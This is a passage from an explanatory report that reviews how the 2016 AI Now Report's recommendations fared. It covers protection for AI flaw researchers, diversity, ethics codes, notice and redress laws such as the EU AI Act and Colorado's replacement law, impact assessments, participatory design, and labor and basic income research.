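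The Office's reasoning is disappointing for researchers but probably right about where the problem now lies. Most people reach an AI model through an account on the developer's servers, and the developer can close that account without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook similarly shut out New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few of the companies had kept the promise. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave researchers concrete protection for good-faith work on safety. The federation wanted Congress to create a legal safe harbor for these researchers.

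Congress has considered milder measures. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill for a voluntary national system for reporting AI flaws. The committee's summary mentions common definitions and a database, but no protection for people who file reports. The committee also added support for independent testing to a separate bill on training AI workers. The recommendation has largely succeeded against the threat that Crawford and colleagues had most reason to fear in 2016, federal prosecution for sending false applications to a website, but outsiders who want to test a company's model still mostly need the company to tolerate it.

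### Diversity and other disciplines

Crawford and colleagues supported their seventh recommendation by noting that women made up 13.7 percent of attendees at the leading machine-learning conference, NIPS (now NeurIPS), in 2015. They were concerned partly about fair access to good jobs, but mainly about what a narrow group of developers would fail to notice.

Later figures are higher than the 13.7 percent, but they measure different groups, so together they are not evidence of steady growth. In 2019 the Canadian company Element AI found that women were 18 percent of authors at 21 leading AI conferences. The 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported that women earned 21.3 percent of new AI doctorates in North America in 2021, about three points more than ten years earlier. In 2024 the European think tank interface examined the profiles of about 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide and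 found that 22 percent were women. The doctorate figures are the most reliable guide because they track the same group over time, and they show slow change.

The other half of the recommendation, on academic disciplines, did better. Researchers had been meeting since 2014 at a small workshop on fairness in machine learning that Solon Barocas, later an author of the AI Now Report, helped found. A dedicated conference on the subject first met at New York University in February 2018. It is now an Association for Computing Machinery conference called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency, and draws lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. Leading AI conferences accepted 1,278 papers on responsible AI in 2024, up from 992 the year before, according to the 2025 AI Index.

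A paper on fairness can still be narrow engineering. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* included a section on formulas for fairness and "the Limits of Technological 'Fixes'". For example, a researcher might adjust a hiring program until it selects equal shares of men and women without asking whether it measures anything relevant to the job. The growth in papers shows that computer scientists took up the subject, but it is weaker evidence that other disciplines gained influence over what gets built.

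Since 2025, the federal government has opposed the half of the recommendation on diversity while supporting the half on research resources. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programs. Meta closed its own that month, and Google dropped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups in February. From April, NSF canceled grants that reviewers from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, judged too focused on diversity. Some of the canceled grants were for AI research, including work on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported NAIRR, but also told the government's standards agency to remove diversity from its guidance on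 AI risk.

NSF has been widening access to computers while cutting grants meant to widen access to the profession. Crawford and colleagues had treated the two kinds of access as parts of the same problem. A student whose college has never taught machine learning gains little from free computing time, and a program that reaches all 50 states can still mostly serve people already in the field.

Support for interdisciplinary work on AI has survived. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 for the Workforce for AI Trust Act, which would have the NSF fund interdisciplinary fellowships for people who build, test and govern AI. The committee added AI's effect on workers as a research subject. The bill has not become law, but the unanimous vote suggests that the parties are not divided over bringing other disciplines into AI.

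### Codes of ethics and teaching

The eighth recommendation was for codes of ethics suited to a time when software makes decisions about people, and for courses in ethics and civil rights for computer science students.

The professional societies responded fairly quickly. The ACM, the largest of them, adopted a new code in 2018, its first since 1992. Under the code, members should avoid discrimination and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should, under the same code, keep reassessing them or not release it. The engineers' society IEEE revised its code in 2020, and members' duties now include helping the public understand what new technologies, including "intelligent systems", can do and how they affect society. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted the ACM's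 text for its members. Outside computing, the American Medical Association adopted its first policy on AI in healthcare in June 2018, though this was a policy rather than a change to doctors' code of ethics.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical decision to make at work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and found that the code had no observable effect.

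The study was not large enough to rule out a modest effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, each had about 84 people, and on a single yes-or-no question the test would miss a true difference of 15 percentage points about half the time. However, the study used eleven scenarios, so an effect had several chances to appear, and the conditions favored the code of ethics. No manager was pressing the participants to ship a product, and they had just been told to use the code, which a developer at work may not have looked at for years.

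A code can also back up someone who already wants to refuse, which the experiment did not examine. An engineer who tells a manager "my profession forbids this" is in a stronger position than one who has only a personal objection, but only if the profession has some power. A doctor who breaks medical rules can lose the license to practice, whereas a developer needs no license and need not join the ACM, whose heaviest penalty is to expel a member. The AI Now Institute had come to a similar view by 2018, when its annual report included a section called "Why Ethics is Not Enough".

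Ethics has not become a general requirement for American computer science degrees. ABET, which accredits computing and engineering programs, requires graduates to be able to make judgments based on legal and ethical principles, but it already had an ethics requirement before 2016. Accreditation is also voluntary, so some of the best-known departments are not accredited. *CS2023*, the joint curriculum guidelines of the ACM, IEEE's Computer Society and AAAI, makes society, ethics and the profession one of its core subjects, but universities do not have to follow the guidelines.

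Ethics teaching has still grown, mostly because individual departments chose to offer it. In 2017 Harvard began sending philosophers into ordinary computer science courses, so that students discuss a question about privacy or discrimination in the same week they learn the technique that raises it. Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard studied 115 technology ethics syllabuses for a 2020 paper and found little agreement on what such a course should contain. Two students with the same degree may have learned different things about ethics, or one may have learned nothing about it.

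## What became of the recommendations on workers and people judged by AI

The remaining four recommendations are meant to help people who don't build AI systems but are affected by their decisions, such as job applicants, benefit claimants and drivers. Governments went beyond funding research here and wrote binding rules, mostly in Europe, but postponed or cut back several of them during 2025 and 2026.

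### Notice, redress and opting out

Crawford and colleagues made their third recommendation because people cannot contest a decision if they don't know that software was involved. They cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had passed in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018, as an early model. It bans decisions made entirely by software when they seriously affect someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, explains that the exceptions include contractual necessity and explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still demand that a human look at the case and can contest the result.

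The word "entirely" leaves a loophole, since a company can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European courts have partly closed it. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber had dismissed drivers automatically, because its staff had little more than a symbolic role. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Even after the Amsterdam ruling, Uber failed to explain its decisions to two of the drivers, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

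The European Commission now wants to replace the general ban with a looser rule. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states dropped that change from a draft of their own position. The wider package containing the proposal was not yet law in late July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the existing ban still applied.

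New York City made the first notable American attempt. A 2017 bill would have made city agencies publish the source code of their decision software and let residents test it with their own data. The City Council passed a much weaker version, which set up a task force to study the matter, with Meredith Whittaker as one of its members. The city never gave the task force a full list of the systems it used, which made it hard to recommend how people should appeal against them. In November 2019 the task force published mostly general principles, and the AI Now Institute responded a month later with a critical "shadow report".

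The federal government came closer to the 2016 wording in October 2022, when the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Two of its five principles were that people should get notice and an explanation, and that they should be able to opt out in favor of a human where appropriate. The blueprint was not binding, but in March 2024 the White House budget office made parts of it mandatory for federal agencies. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced its rules that April. The new rules still require agencies to offer human review and appeals when AI has a large effect on people's rights or safety, but no longer require a way to opt out. The blueprint is now available only in the archive of the Biden White House's website.

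The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than any of these on paper. It sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Organizations must tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using one at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

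These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. A second provision, which may matter more, exempts systems already in use on the new starting date unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs screening software in November 2027 could keep it for years without meeting the duties.

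The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a harmful decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The consumer federation BEUC takes credit for this right in its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in that chapter, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

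Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before the original took effect. In May 2024 it became the first state with a comprehensive AI law, due to start on 1 February 2026, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The legislature delayed that law and then replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on notice and appeals instead, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

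Suppose a landlord's software rejects an applicant because it has confused her with someone who was evicted. Under the new law, as summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the landlord must give notice that such software is in use and, within 30 days of the refusal, describe in plain language what it did. The applicant can have the false eviction removed and ask a person to reconsider. If her record is accurate but the software gives low scores to people in her line of work, she can only ask for the human review, because scores and predictions are not open to correction, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* (2026).

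She also gets no new right to sue. The state attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the problem first. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce dislikes that promise because it is not binding (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Applicants have at least as much reason to dislike the promise, since most wrong decisions are neither egregious nor intentional.

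California's rules start on the same day and are closer to what Crawford and colleagues recommended. Businesses must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But the rules cover only software that makes decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand the output, weigh it with other information, and have the authority to change the result. An employer who wants to avoid the rules must therefore give a person real power over the decision.

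### Methods of impact assessment

The fifth recommendation was to develop methods for studying how AI systems affect people once an agency or company is using them, and to make those methods part of government's work.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a 2018 AI Now Institute report by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, proposed adapting the studies that governments require before they build a road or a dam to automated decision systems. If a city wanted software to flag families for visits by child-protection staff, for example, the agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system and a list of those it used or planned to use. It would then assess the new system, including who might be wrongly flagged and how it would detect those errors. Outside researchers would examine the system before and after it went into use. Residents would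 comment on the assessment before the city bought the software. If the agency ignored a serious problem, residents could challenge the assessment or the system through a formal process.

Canada adopted a more mechanical version for its federal government in a directive that took effect in April 2019. Officials answer roughly a hundred questions about a planned system, such as how long its effects last and whether they can be reversed. The answers produce a risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, that places the system in one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. Software may decide by itself at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. Their department publishes the result.

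A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for precautions, such as consultation and testing, gets a 15 percent reduction in its risk score. A system that starts at 55 percent is in the third level, where a human must decide. The reduction moves it below 50 percent, into the second level, where a human is no longer required. This rewards good preparation, but it also lets officials remove a safeguard with their own answers about how careful they have been. The 2018 proposal had relied on outside researchers and residents to catch such problems.

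New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies a narrower method to private companies. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools each year for bias by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that a tool is being used. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

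Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools, and the law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether that is the case, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit went badly has a reason to decide that it is exempt, so the published ratios probably make the tools look better than they are.

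The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce a rule about hidden software, because a candidate who gets no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

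Canada still requires its impact assessments, and the April 2025 rules require American federal agencies to assess AI systems with large effects. Elsewhere, such requirements have been weakened or delayed. Colorado's 2024 law would have required impact assessments from private companies, but its replacement moved away from them after criticism from businesses, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* describes. The AI Act will require public bodies, lenders and some insurers to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but this duty, among others, has been postponed to December 2027.

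### Design with affected communities

The sixth recommendation is based on the idea that people affected by a system know things its developers don't. A tenant, for example, knows which kinds of mistakes turn up in eviction records. Crawford and colleagues wanted such people involved in the design early enough to change it.

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, made a serious attempt at this. Its staff had to decide which of many organizations should receive each donation of surplus food. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with the charity's donors, volunteers, recipients and staff (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, such as a nearby pantry and a more distant one in a poorer district. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the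 system converted the rankings to points and recommended the organizations with the highest totals.

Lee and colleagues found that the process improved both the distribution of food and participants' sense that it was fair. It also exposed inconsistencies in staff's earlier decisions. But the conditions were favorable, because everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and nobody stood to lose a job or go to jail. Drivers and Uber, by contrast, disagree about what the software is for, and a better way of combining their rankings would not resolve that disagreement.

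Consulting people often doesn't give them a say in the important choices. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) of "participation-washing", in which a company collects people's views or unpaid work and presents this as consent. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most participation consisted of consulting people on limited questions, and that few projects let participants decide what to build or whether to build it. In November 2026, the third AI100 panel found that the public has had little say in the development of AI as a whole. Of the eight recommendations, this one has probably produced the fewest results in ten years.

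### Labor rules and income

The second recommendation responded to concerns that software was changing working conditions faster than labor law could follow, and that automation would hurt the lowest-paid workers most. Crawford and colleagues cited President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, which estimated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour and 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40.

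The figures are less solid than they look. They come from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine features such as how much an occupation depends on persuasion or finger dexterity. They then used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The Council's economists sorted the occupations by wage.

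The Council's annual report of February 2016 gave 83 percent as the median probability of automation for jobs paying under $20 an hour. In December, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) instead gave 83 percent as the share of those jobs that would come under pressure. But a median of 83 percent means only that half of the jobs score higher and half lower. It does not show how many will be automated. The December report also gave a much lower estimate from researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations and found about 9 percent of jobs at high risk.

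Low-paid work has not collapsed since. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that pay rose fastest at the bottom after the pandemic, enough to undo roughly a third of the growth in American wage inequality since 1980. Frey and Osborne had written of "perhaps a decade or two", so their forecast could still come true, but newer evidence suggests that different workers are at risk. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported that the workers most exposed to AI are better paid and better educated than average. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among these workers since late 2022, though employers may have slowed their hiring of young people. Anthropic sells AI, and the technology has improved a good deal since March, but Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford had found something similar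 in payroll records in 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones.

The case for new labor rules never depended on those forecasts. Seattle's council passed a law on work schedules on 19 September 2016, three days before the AI Now Report appeared. The law requires large retail and restaurant chains to post schedules 14 days ahead and pay extra for late changes, which moves some of the cost of a bad staffing forecast back to the employer. Kristen Harknett, Daniel Schneider and Véronique Irwin compared workers there with similar workers elsewhere, and found in 2021 that the law had made schedules more predictable and improved workers' sleep and financial security. Few labor rules in this field have such direct evidence of their effects. Because the law regulates schedules rather than the software that produces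 them, it does not become outdated when the software changes.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers businesses like Uber. If the facts indicate that a platform controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5.5 million of the EU's 28 million platform workers might be wrongly classified as self-employed.

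Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Spain's experience suggests that any effect may take a while to appear. It introduced a similar presumption for delivery riders in 2021, but Glovo, one of the largest delivery companies there, kept using self-employed riders despite heavy fines. Glovo announced only in December 2024 that it would employ them.

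The AI Now Report also recommended research on new approaches to income, and such research followed. In the largest American trial of its kind, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. A control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund the trial.

In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower, but they received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so they were still almost $10,000 better off. They mostly used the extra time for leisure, and the researchers found no sign of the move into better jobs that supporters of such payments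 had hoped for.

Both sides of the argument over basic income can cite these results, but they are limited evidence for either. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. They also lived in an economy with plenty of work, while the 2016 proposals were meant for one in which automation had made work scarce.
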